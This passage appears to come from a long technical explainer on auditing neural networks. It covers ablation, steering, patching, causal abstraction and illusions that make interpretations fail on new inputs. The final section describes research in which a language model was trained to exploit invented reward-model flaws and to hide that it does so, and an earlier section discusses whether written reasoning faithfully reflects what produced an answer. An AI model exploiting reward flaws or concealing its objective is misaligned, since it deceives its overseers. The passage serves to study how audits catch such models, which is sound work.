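The replication also found that after ambiguous sentences, the lens on Qwen often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", which the original study had not reported. In an example the researchers selected, Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but it listed the health benefits of eggs when they pushed its activations away from those tokens. They consider the finding preliminary, partly because such a push can simply damage the model. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies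 have the same concept, but that the lens can't show it because no single English token expresses it.

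## Changing activations to test what the model relies on

Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations tested whether its answer relied on the unstated animal. Researchers also run such tests by removing or adding a concept. However, an intervention can change the output for reasons other than the model's reliance on the concept, and it can leave the output unchanged even when the model does rely on it.

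### Removing a concept

Suppose a probe has given the auditor a ruler direction **v** with length 1. To remove the ruler from an activation **h**, the auditor moves the activation to the average position along that direction:

**h**′ = **h** − [(**h** − **m**)·**v**]**v**,

where **m** is the average activation. If **m** = (0, 0), **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and **h** = (2, 1), then **h**·**v** = 2 and **h**′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose product with **v** is zero. The rest of the network then processes **h**′ instead of **h**. Researchers call this ablation.

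*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) used ablation to test which concepts language models rely on. According to *LEACE* (2023), the researchers removed concepts such as parts of speech from the activations and measured how the model's predictions for hidden words changed. They removed each concept by training a probe, deleting the direction it found, and repeating with a new probe, because a second probe can often find the same concept along another direction.

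Repeated deletion can remove so much information that the model does badly no matter which concept is targeted. An auditor can check for this by deleting random directions instead. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports a comparison on BERT in which repeated deletion cut the model's score from 57 to 17 when it removed a concept, but to 9 when it removed random directions. The drop to 17 was therefore no evidence that BERT relied on the concept. With two newer methods, removing random directions left the score at about 57, while removing the concept lowered it to 45 with one method and 48 with the other.

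LEACE, a newer method, prevents any linear classifier from predicting the concept. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, the model's guesses hardly got worse until layer 8, and they suffered most at layer 11. Linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers, so an auditor who relied on probe accuracy would have looked in the wrong place. The early layers may matter more than this result suggests, though, because later layers can recover the part of speech if the word itself is still in the activation. The erasure may also leave nonlinear traces that the model can use.

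### Adding or swapping a concept

The auditor can add a concept, which is called steering, by computing **h**′ = **h** + *α***v**, where *α* sets the strength. If steering along the ruler direction raises the melanoma scores of photographs without rulers, the later layers can respond to that direction. But the activations from real photographs may never lie so far along it, and the direction may affect the score for a reason unrelated to rulers. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that the language model Llama 3.1 8B has a direction that raises or lowers its answers to addition problems by ten. An auditor who finds such a direction can control the answer but may have learned little about how the model adds.

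In the third kind of test, called patching, the auditor copies part of an activation from one input to another. The same paper gives the example of the sums 27 + 64 and 18 + 11. Only the first requires carrying a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. If the auditor could copy only "no carry" from the second sum to the first, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. Copying the whole activation would be less informative, because the model might answer 29.

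With patching, the auditor does not have to choose how strong to make the change, because the copied values come from a real input. But the result combines activations from two inputs, and the model may never produce that combination on its own.

### When removing a concept changes nothing

Deleting one neuron may have no effect, as in the network with two ruler neurons, either of which was enough on its own. A network can also have a backup that becomes active only after another part fails. Suppose part A adds 1 to the melanoma score when it detects a ruler. Part B comes later and also detects rulers, but it adds only what A has failed to add.

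| Change to the network | A adds | B adds | Total for a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete A and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who deletes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. A search for parts that respond to rulers would also miss B, because B adds nothing on ordinary photographs. The test in the last row reveals the backup by removing A while holding B at its usual value. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control when they held J-space amounts fixed.

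Language models seem to have backups of this kind. Sutter and colleagues cite two studies in which models compensated for parts that researchers had removed, so they don't treat a small drop in accuracy as proof that a model ignores something. In a large network, it is hard to know which parts to hold fixed.

Whether a null result misleads depends on the question. An engineer can correctly conclude from it that deleting A won't stop the false alarms, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't normally use A to detect rulers.

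### Concepts shared by an answer and its stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People want to monitor models by reading this text, but it can sound plausible without describing what produced the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ablation to compare the written reasoning with what produced the answer.

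They ran five open models on four sets of questions, once with written reasoning and once without, and kept only the questions on which both runs gave the same answer. At the position of the answer, they used one sparse autoencoder to list the features active in each run. They then deleted the features that the two lists shared from the run without reasoning and measured

Δ*p* = probability of the answer before deletion − probability after deletion.

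If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, Δ*p* is 0.7.

Deleting the shared features lowered the probability far more than deleting the same number of random features active in only one run, which had almost no effect. Random deletions of matching size also did little. But the amount of overlap did not predict the effect well. When the activations in the two runs were more similar than the median, Δ*p* was above its own median only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if similarity and Δ*p* were unrelated. An auditor who measured only how similar the concepts were would have learned very little about which ones the answer depended on.

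The effect also varied with depth and usually peaked in the middle to late layers, for example at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B on one set of logic questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Δ*p* could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so whether the model looked faithful could depend on which layer was tested.

Wang and colleagues interpret a high Δ*p* as evidence that the stated reasoning is faithful. I would claim less, since both runs contain the same question and end in the same answer. A model that chose its answer immediately and then invented a justification could activate the same features in both runs, and deleting them would still produce a high Δ*p*. The experiment shows that the direct answer depends on the shared features, but not that the reasoning text helped produce the answer. Deleting an equal number of the most active features had only a slightly larger effect, so the two sets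 of features may largely overlap.

The researchers also found features that had a large effect but never appeared in the written reasoning. So even when the reasoning and the answer use the same concepts, an auditor who reads the text can miss some of them.

### Testing a whole algorithm

After finding which concepts a model relies on, an auditor can use causal abstraction to test a proposed explanation of how the model combines them. The auditor writes the explanation as a simple algorithm, proposes where the network keeps each intermediate result, and checks whether changing those results affects the network's output as it would affect the algorithm's.

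Suppose a network sees two pairs of items and has to say whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. The auditor proposes this algorithm:

1. Let *P* be "yes" if the items in the left pair are equal.
2. Let *Q* be "yes" if the items in the right pair are equal.
3. Answer "yes" if *P* and *Q* are the same.

The auditor suspects that certain neurons hold *P*. To test this, they run the network on two inputs. For the base input, AA BC, *P* is "yes", *Q* is "no" and the correct answer is "no". For the source input, AB CC, *P* is "no", *Q* is "yes" and the correct answer is also "no". They then run the base input again with the suspected neurons set to their values from the source. With *P* = "no" from the source and *Q* = "no" from the base, the algorithm predicts "yes". If the network also outputs "yes", it can't have copied that answer from either original run, because both answers were "no".

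This swap is called an interchange intervention. The auditor repeats it with many pairs of inputs. If the network gives the predicted answer in 870 of 1,000 swaps, the interchange-intervention accuracy is 87%. The table shows how two wrong locations would score with AA BC as the base.

| *P* and *Q* in the source | Predicted answer | Answer if the neurons do nothing | Answer if the neurons hold the source's final answer |
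|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | no | no | yes |
| yes, no | no | no | no |
| no, yes | yes | no | no |
| no, no | yes | no | yes |

Each wrong location matches the prediction in two of the four rows, so both score 50% if all four kinds of source are equally common. In that case, 87% is about three-quarters of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. An auditor who used mostly sources of the second kind would get a high score from neurons that do nothing.

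### Learning where the network keeps a variable

A network may spread *P* over many neurons that also carry other information, so swapping whole neurons would change that information too. Auditors therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function *φ* that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers, then apply the inverse of *φ* to convert the list back into an ordinary activation.

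For example, suppose the sum of two neurons holds *P* and their difference holds something else. The base activation is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source activation is (0, 2), with a sum of 2 and a difference of −2. If we give the base the source's sum of 2 and keep its own difference of 2, the activation becomes (2, 0). Each neuron now has a value it had in neither the base nor the source, but the swap has changed only *P*.

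Nobody knows the right map *φ* in advance, so Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search, which learns it. A computer adjusts *φ* so that swaps make the network give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The auditor then measures accuracy on swaps held out from training. One worry is that training rewards the map for producing the algorithm's answers whether or not the network contains the algorithm.

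According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even if a network and an algorithm agree exactly under interventions, that does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

### Why almost any algorithm can be made to fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the worry is justified when the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five conditions, some alignment map gives a perfect match between a network and any algorithm for the same task:

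- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number in each layer left over.
- The network already solves the task.

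The researchers prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second condition with probability 1, at least in exact arithmetic. The third condition can fail for some rare tokens in a large vocabulary, though earlier work suggests that this seldom matters.

The main idea of the proof is to use the map *φ* as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so *φ* can give input 3 the code (3, 3) and input 7 the code (7, 7). The auditor then declares that the first number holds *P*. Either number identifies the input, so the first contains enough information to work out *P*.

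Now use input 7 as the base and input 3 as the source. The swap produces the code (3, 7), which no real input has, so we can define the map to send it to any activation. We can use the code to look up *P* for input 3 and *Q* for input 7, then work out the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that some activation makes the network give that answer, and the researchers show that there are far more such activations than codes. We can therefore assign an unused activation to (3, 7) and a different one to each of the other mixed codes. The proof repeats this layer by layer and keeps the leftover numbers as a record of everything that came before.

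The resulting accuracy is 100%, but the map does all the computation. The network only needs to be able to give each possible answer when it receives a suitable activation.

Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. In one of their tests, the proposed algorithm for the pairs task copied the first item and did everything else in a single step, and even their nonlinear maps stayed at about 50%. A map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but couldn't fit a training set of 1.28 million, which the researchers attribute to the map's limited capacity.

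### Random networks that pass the test

In other tests, the learned maps were powerful enough to give misleading results. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. Rotations, the simplest kind of map that mixes neurons, matched the two-variable algorithm well in the first layers and much worse in the third. An auditor might have concluded that the network no longer uses *P* and *Q* by the third layer. With more complicated maps, however, every layer reached nearly perfect accuracy. An untrained network with random weights reached more than 80% in the best of five runs.

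The second task, called indirect-object identification, uses language models. A text introduces Juana and Kristi and later says "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, and the algorithm outputs the other person's name. If the auditor replaces the variable's value with "first" from another text, the algorithm predicts "Kristi".

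The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learned the task. With nonlinear maps, models of every size reached 100% accuracy on swaps while their weights were still random.

The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they violate its last condition, but the same mechanism probably explains the result. Without a swap, *φ* and its inverse cancel out, and the model fails the task on its own. With a swap, the map can rewrite the activation and supply the answer. An auditor should therefore always check how well the network does the task without swaps, because if it succeeds only with them, the intervention is probably doing the task.

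Finding such a map can take patience. For the random 31-million-parameter model, training seemed to stall for about 2,000 steps before the error suddenly dropped. An auditor who had stopped during the stall would have reported, on weak evidence, that the algorithm didn't fit.

Training does affect how complicated the map has to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A map with eight layers matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later, and linear maps improved roughly as the model did. So how simple a map can be and still succeed seems more informative than whether any map succeeds.

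Testing on new names also helped distinguish the trained model from the random one. In the main experiment, the same names appeared in the texts used to fit the map and to test it. When the researchers tested on names not used to fit the map, the alignment failed for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained one, nonlinear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well. The random model's original score must have depended on the particular names, as one would expect from something like a lookup table.

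### Why linear maps help, and what they assume

One way out is to allow only linear maps, which can stretch and mix the numbers in an activation but can't look up answers one input at a time. Sutter and colleagues tested this with networks whose algorithm they knew. The task has three pairs, and *P*, *Q* and *R* say whether the items in each are equal. Two algorithms always give the same answer:

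(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*), and *Q* and (*P* or *R*).

They trained one network to use the first algorithm and keep "*P* and *Q*" and "*Q* and *R*" in separate groups of neurons in its second layer. Linear maps fit that algorithm better, with almost 100% accuracy against about 75% for the other. When they trained another network to use the second algorithm, linear maps fit that one better, with almost 100% against about 65%. Nonlinear maps scored nearly 100% for both algorithms in both networks, so their accuracy didn't show which algorithm each network was using.

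This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish algorithms, but only when their assumption is true. The researchers built these networks so that separate neurons held each variable. An ordinary network may represent a variable in a way that no linear map can isolate. In the earlier example where linear probes failed, only the product of two numbers encoded the ruler. A linear map that can swap only one direction would fail there too, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the network has no ruler variable.

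The non-linear representation dilemma is that linear maps can miss real variables, while unrestricted maps can find variables that aren't there. Researchers had the same argument about how strong a probe should be and, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, never settled that either. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the concept has a linear form, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They suspect that the close match between linear maps and the progress of training is evidence that models store concepts linearly, but say they can't justify this formally.

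I think auditors can still learn something without settling how networks store concepts. They can test several kinds of map on the trained network and on random ones, using inputs with new names or objects, and report the accuracy of each. An algorithm has passed a fairly demanding test if it fits the trained network with a simple map, but fits the random ones only with a complicated map that fails on new names.

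### The subspace illusion

Some false results remain even when the map is restricted to a single direction. In 2023, Makelov and others described an "interpretability illusion", which Sutter and colleagues summarise and extend.

Suppose we look at two numbers in a layer. The first is −1 for photographs without a ruler and 1 for photographs with one, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every ordinary photograph, but increasing it would trigger an alarm. Ordinary photographs therefore have the activation (−1, 0) or (1, 0), and this layer doesn't contribute to the network's response to rulers.

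The auditor swaps the position along a direction halfway between the two, using the photograph without a ruler as the base and the one with a ruler as the source. The source activation minus the base activation is (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the halfway direction is (1, 1). Adding that part to the base gives (0, 1), which raises the second number from 0 to 1 and sets off the network's alarm. Swapping the entire activation would give (1, 0) and no alarm. A partial swap that has more effect than a complete one is a warning sign, so the alarm is weak evidence that the auditor has found the ruler variable.

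Wu and others replied in 2024 that a direction the model really uses can look much like the illusion. Suppose an earlier layer writes "ruler" as (1, 1) and "no ruler" as (−1, −1), while later layers read only the second number. Half of the ruler direction then lies in a part of the layer that has no effect. But swapping along it turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), the activation a real ruler produces. So a result isn't necessarily false just because its direction includes a part with no effect.

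An auditor could tell the two examples apart by recording both numbers for ordinary photographs. In Wu's case, the second number changes when a real ruler appears, while in Makelov's it stays at 0. The general dispute is harder to settle, partly because the answer depends on how one defines causation, as Wu and others point out.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that recording ordinary activations may not be enough, because a map can join two unrelated directions that are both active on ordinary inputs.

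Its first example is a deliberately absurd search for a variable in Pythia-1b that makes the verb singular after "man" and plural after "woman". English has no such rule, so a competent model shouldn't follow one. But a model can store the subject's gender as one number, *g*, and whether the verb should be plural as another, *n*. Let *g* be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and *n* be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so the activations (*g*, *n*) are (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman".

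The map, which is linear and easy to invert, rewrites each activation as *g* and *n* − *g*. For "man", these are −1 and 0. The auditor replaces *g* with the value for "woman", which is 1, and keeps *n* − *g* at 0. Inverting the map then gives *n* = 1, so the model uses a plural verb. Gender now seems to control the verb, but only because the map connects them.

The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always make this connection if one direction separates the inputs clearly, another controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In practice, rotations had only a limited effect on the verbs, but the effect became strong when the map could also stretch and skew two of the numbers.

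The second example is more worrying because a sensible auditor might believe it. A published benchmark proposes that models add two-digit numbers using a variable for "carry the one". Rotations fail to find that variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but swaps made with the slightly more flexible maps change the answer by ten, as predicted. An auditor could easily report that the flexible maps had found a variable that the rotations missed.

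To check, the researchers deleted the two-dimensional part of the layer that the map used. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The small drop suggests that the part the map used may contribute a little, but the model clearly doesn't need it to add. Other parts of the model could still have taken over its role, so Sutter and colleagues call the result strong evidence rather than proof.

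They also moved activations to different points in that two-dimensional part and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without carrying separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other, at right angles to it. When they repeated this with a real grammatical rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the two directions could line up. An auditor usually runs this test to find out whether two directions are unrelated. The contrast helps, but right angles don't prove that they are, and the paper doesn't define "unrelated" exactly.

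A more practical check is to try a false algorithm. Sutter and colleagues changed the addition algorithm so that "carry" shifted the answer by a number other than ten, and the same kind of map could make the model match that version too. There's no reason to think Llama adds this way. If a map can make a model match a wrong algorithm, matching the right one is weak evidence that the model uses it.

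## Simple descriptions that fail on new inputs

A wrong description can match a network even without a flexible map if the auditor tests it only on inputs like those used to fit it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They simplified each model and compared the simplified version with the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

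### Closing brackets

The transformers learned to close brackets. After `(({})`, for example, one bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket has to be `)`. The training data had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets, but about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting.

A transformer uses attention to move information between positions. Each position has two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with its query. In these models, the first layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each position. The second layer then uses the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

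Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications of the second layer. The first kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most. The second replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few cluster centres. The third made each position attend only to the position with the highest score.

A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 directions gave the same answers as the original nearly 100% of the time on arrangements from the training data. Their answers differed considerably on new arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly. Simplifying by clustering had the same problem. An auditor who relied on either description would have underestimated how well the original model handled new arrangements.

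The simplified versions seem to have kept whether the depth is odd or even but lost precision about the exact depth. In `(({})`, the depth after the last bracket is 1, and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the first `(`, so the correct prediction is `)`. But the latest opening bracket at any odd depth is `{`, at depth 3, so a description that tracks only odd and even predicts `}`. If no sequence went deeper than two levels, an auditor would find perfect agreement, because the odd-or-even rule is always right at those depths.

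The "familiar" test set was also unusually easy. Short arrangements are the most likely to repeat, so its longest sequence had only 28 brackets. Nearly all new sequences drawn in the same way as the training data had new arrangements, and the results on these sequences closely matched those on the long unfamiliar ones. So some of the failure was on ordinary inputs, and a fresh random sample would have revealed it.

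A description in which the model attends to only a single position had the opposite error. It was accurate except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original model, because the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over others. An auditor using this description would have overestimated how well the model handles deeper nesting.

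### Code in other languages

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified the models' attention heads, the units that each compute attention separately, one at a time by dropping directions. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated words than for spaces and Java keywords. One head seems to copy words from earlier in the function. With that head simplified, the model matched the original 75% of the time on repeated words in Java, and as little as 61% of the time in the other languages.

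There was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also helps to predict the bracket. There was also no clear gap for new phrases with "jump" in a language of simple commands, even though the verb had appeared only by itself in training. A description fails on new inputs that depend on information it has dropped. An auditor should therefore hold out whole structures or languages, and score each kind of prediction separately so that easy characters don't hide errors on hard ones.

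Refitting the description with some unfamiliar data might close part of the gap. But a direction can matter even if activations vary little along it, like the hard feature in Lampinen's small network. It makes more sense to choose which directions to keep by whether dropping them changes answers on held-out structures than by how much variance they explain. All these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could do more damage.

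### A neuron with three meanings

A label, like a simplified model, can fail on new inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and cases.

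The researchers repeated this for 25 neurons and 33 random directions. They showed people the top ten sentences for each from one collection at a time, mixed in with randomly chosen sets of ten. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the network uses that neuron as a unit.

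Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by where sentences lie in BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction within one collection therefore tend to be similar to each other. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there, and some reported far more than others.

Some directions keep their meaning across collections. For each neuron, the researchers sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. It did for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections. The rates expected by chance are 1.7% in one collection and almost zero in all four.

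*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a refusal feature from a dictionary that researchers identified in chats but that did not carry over to web text. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found that dictionary features trained only on text also worked on images, though the researchers call this very preliminary. An auditor should check a label on several collections of data before using it. This won't catch every gap, since absorption can make a feature miss examples even within one collection.

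### A linear stand-in for house prices

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict house prices in California, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Fidelity here is the fraction of the variance in the network's predictions that the formula explains.

The training data covered only the middle 80% of incomes. In the table, each error is the root-mean-square difference from the real prices.

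| Homes | Fidelity | Network's error | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Eshbaugh takes the drop to 0.289 as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear for low-income homes. That may be right, but fidelity also falls when the network's predictions vary less. If the formula's predictions typically differ from the network's by 0.3, and the network's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5, fidelity is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. With the same typical error and a standard deviation of 0.36, fidelity is 0.31. An auditor should therefore also report the typical error, separately for each end of the range.

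For high-income homes, the formula still described the network about as well as before, but the network itself predicted prices poorly, with nearly double its earlier error. Checking a description against the network can't reveal this, so an audit also needs to check the network against real outcomes from the new group.

If the network really is more nonlinear for low-income homes, a separate formula for them would be worth the few extra parameters. The auditor can check by fitting one and testing its predictions on low-income homes left out of the fit.

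### When the dictionary's directions no longer fit

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason why learned dictionaries can fail on new text. It covers sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they rebuild the output of one part of a layer from that part's input. Both learn directions that suit the activations they were trained on, but the model's activations on other text may lie mostly along different directions.

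Suppose familiar activations lie along (1, 0) and a dictionary can represent only that direction. If new activations lie along (0.8, 0.6), the dictionary recovers 0.8² = 64% of their squared length and loses the other 36%. With many directions, Lim and colleagues compare the space that the dictionary mainly covers with the space where most of the new activations lie. They call the distance between the two the faithfulness gap, Δ, and prove that

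*a*Δ² ≤ avoidable loss ≤ *b*Δ².

The avoidable loss is how much more the dictionary's space loses than the best space of the same size. The constants *a* and *b* depend on how unevenly the new activations spread over their directions.

In a toy network, the gap and the dictionary's error both rose steadily as the researchers gradually rotated and stretched the inputs. For GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, they compared familiar text with newer web pages, financial filings and misleading prompts designed to cause false answers. The largest possible gap was 11.31. For GPT-2's transcoder, the gap was 5.89 on familiar text, 6.17 on newer web pages, 9.79 on financial filings and 9.97 on the misleading prompts. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, it was already 9.76 on familiar text and rose only to about 11, so the explanation fits transcoders better.

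The proposed correction first rotates the dictionary towards the new activations, then refits its directions. It needs about 2,000 activations, no labels and less than three seconds for either model. To test it, the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with the transcoder's reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. On the misleading prompts, the correction reduced this change from 0.047 to 0.001, while retraining a transcoder from scratch on the new data increased it to 0.276. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, correcting a sparse autoencoder reduced the change only from 0.065 to 0.060.

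A dictionary can close the gap and still find features that matter less to the model's answer. The researchers also deleted the 32 most important features and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell. A larger drop means the dictionary has found features that matter more. The original transcoder scored 0.74 on this test. Rotation alone reduced the gap to zero but lowered the result to 0.44, refitting alone raised it to 0.85, and the two together gave 0.96.

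An auditor can compare activation statistics before using an old dictionary on new text, and may be able to adjust the dictionary instead of training a larger one. The adjustment keeps the same features active but changes their directions, so the auditor should check their labels again.

### A rare region that becomes common

In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) proves that a small hidden error can grow when the mix of inputs changes. Let *P* be the distribution of the audit data and *L*(*f*, *P*) the average loss of *f* on it. The theorem assumes that

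- every loss lies between 0 and some maximum *B*,
- on *P*, the average losses of the description and the model differ by at most *ε*, and
- in some region *A*, the description's loss exceeds the model's by at least *δ* on average.

Now take a share *w* of the new data from *A* and the rest from *P*, so that *P*′ = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wP*(· | *A*). Then

*L*(description, *P*′) − *L*(model, *P*′) ≥ *wδ* − *ε*.

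The proof is that the data from *A* contribute at least *wδ* to the difference, and the rest can reduce it by at most (1 − *w*)*ε*.

Suppose an unusual scale bar appears in 1% of the audit photographs. The description disagrees with the melanoma network on 60% of those and agrees on all the others. If the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, then *ε* = 0.006, *δ* = 0.6, and the description looks 99.4% accurate. Another clinic uses that bar much more often, so *w* = 0.3. By the theorem, the description disagrees with the network on at least 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.006 = 17.4% of that clinic's photographs. The exact figure is 18.4%, because the bar appears in 30.7% of them.

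A clause about the bar is worth adding if it takes fewer bits than listing the exceptions it removes. Among 1,000 audit photographs there are six exceptions, which take about 50 bits to list, so a 100-bit clause that removes all six isn't worth adding. At the other clinic there are 184 exceptions, which take nearly 700 bits even with an efficient code, so the same clause makes the total description much shorter. As with the cats and dogs, the auditor should weight the inputs to match actual use.

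A simpler description can match a network exactly if the network has redundant parts, so Li goes somewhat too far in concluding that no single simplifying explanation stays valid under every distribution. If the loss measures errors against real diagnoses, a modest shift can also change the true model's own average loss by up to *wB*, which here is 30 percentage points. Li's claim that such a shift reveals the explanation's errors without harming the model is therefore also somewhat too strong.

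The theorem also covers only regions that already occur in *P*, so it doesn't apply to a scale bar that appears in none of the audit photographs.

### Many explanations instead of one

Li's alternative is a set of explanations, named after the Rashomon set, which statisticians use for all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. An explanation *E* belongs to the set if

distance(*E*, true explanation) ≤ *θ* and *L*(model guided by *E*) ≤ *L*(best model) + *θ*.

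Li looks for such explanations by having language models explain a table of data, make predictions from the explanation and revise the instructions after mistakes. Separate runs start from differently worded instructions, and each round hides a random 20% of the columns. The method then combines the explanations into one. Li reports better predictions of customer losses, patient survival and clicks on live streams.

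The combined explanation is still a single simplified description, so the theorem applies to it too. Explanations written from the same data can also all miss the same thing. The definition depends on a true explanation, which an auditor doesn't have. Li's method mainly aims to explain patterns in the data, not the behaviour of a network that someone else trained.

Different circuits can fit equally well, as in the XOR network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this "circuit non-uniqueness". A set of descriptions that fit equally well is still useful for choosing tests. If two of them disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong about it. For example, if one description is that the melanoma network responds to evenly spaced ticks and another is that it responds to dark ticks, the auditor should try evenly spaced pale ones.

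### Choosing what to hold out

New combinations of familiar concepts are another good test. In a toy example in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data combined concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Even sparse autoencoders trained on the true concept values failed on the missing pair. For the melanoma network, this would mean holding out all photographs that show both a ruler and ink. Inputs designed to break a description are an even harder test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites 2024 work in which circuits did poorly on such inputs.

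An auditor who has no new inputs can at least check whether a description depends on a few particular examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search for a circuit on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the parts that provably survive small changes to the dataset. A circuit that fails this check is unlikely to work on new kinds of input, but one that passes may still fail on them.

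Held-out results also matter when choosing between descriptions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of automatically discovered circuits of equal size. In some pairs, the circuit that matched the model better during validation did worse on held-out inputs. In one setting, choosing the better match in those pairs lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

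An auditor can learn little from a description's poor result on new inputs if it never fitted the familiar ones. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for circuits on one version of a task and tested them on others. With one search method, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 even on the version they were found on, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a fully disabled one. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions about the model's mechanism from those circuits' scores on the other versions.

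## Audits of whole language models

In most of the tests so far, the auditor already knew which concept or task to examine. An auditor of a whole language model may know only that something could be wrong with it. The model can write about almost anything, so no list of candidate concepts can be complete. If the audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed the problem. To learn how much an audit can miss, researchers audit models in which they have deliberately planted a problem.

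### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and others introduced this kind of exercise, which they call an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a secret objective and gave it to four teams who did not know the objective.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of a person. The language model learns to give answers that score well, so if the reward model has a flaw, such as scoring flattery too highly, the language model can learn to exploit it.

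Marks and others used 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, describe how it learned them. The first stage of training included documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which supposedly found that all reward models share these flaws. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Hiding was part of the objective because one invented flaw was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit training may have distorted a model's behaviour.

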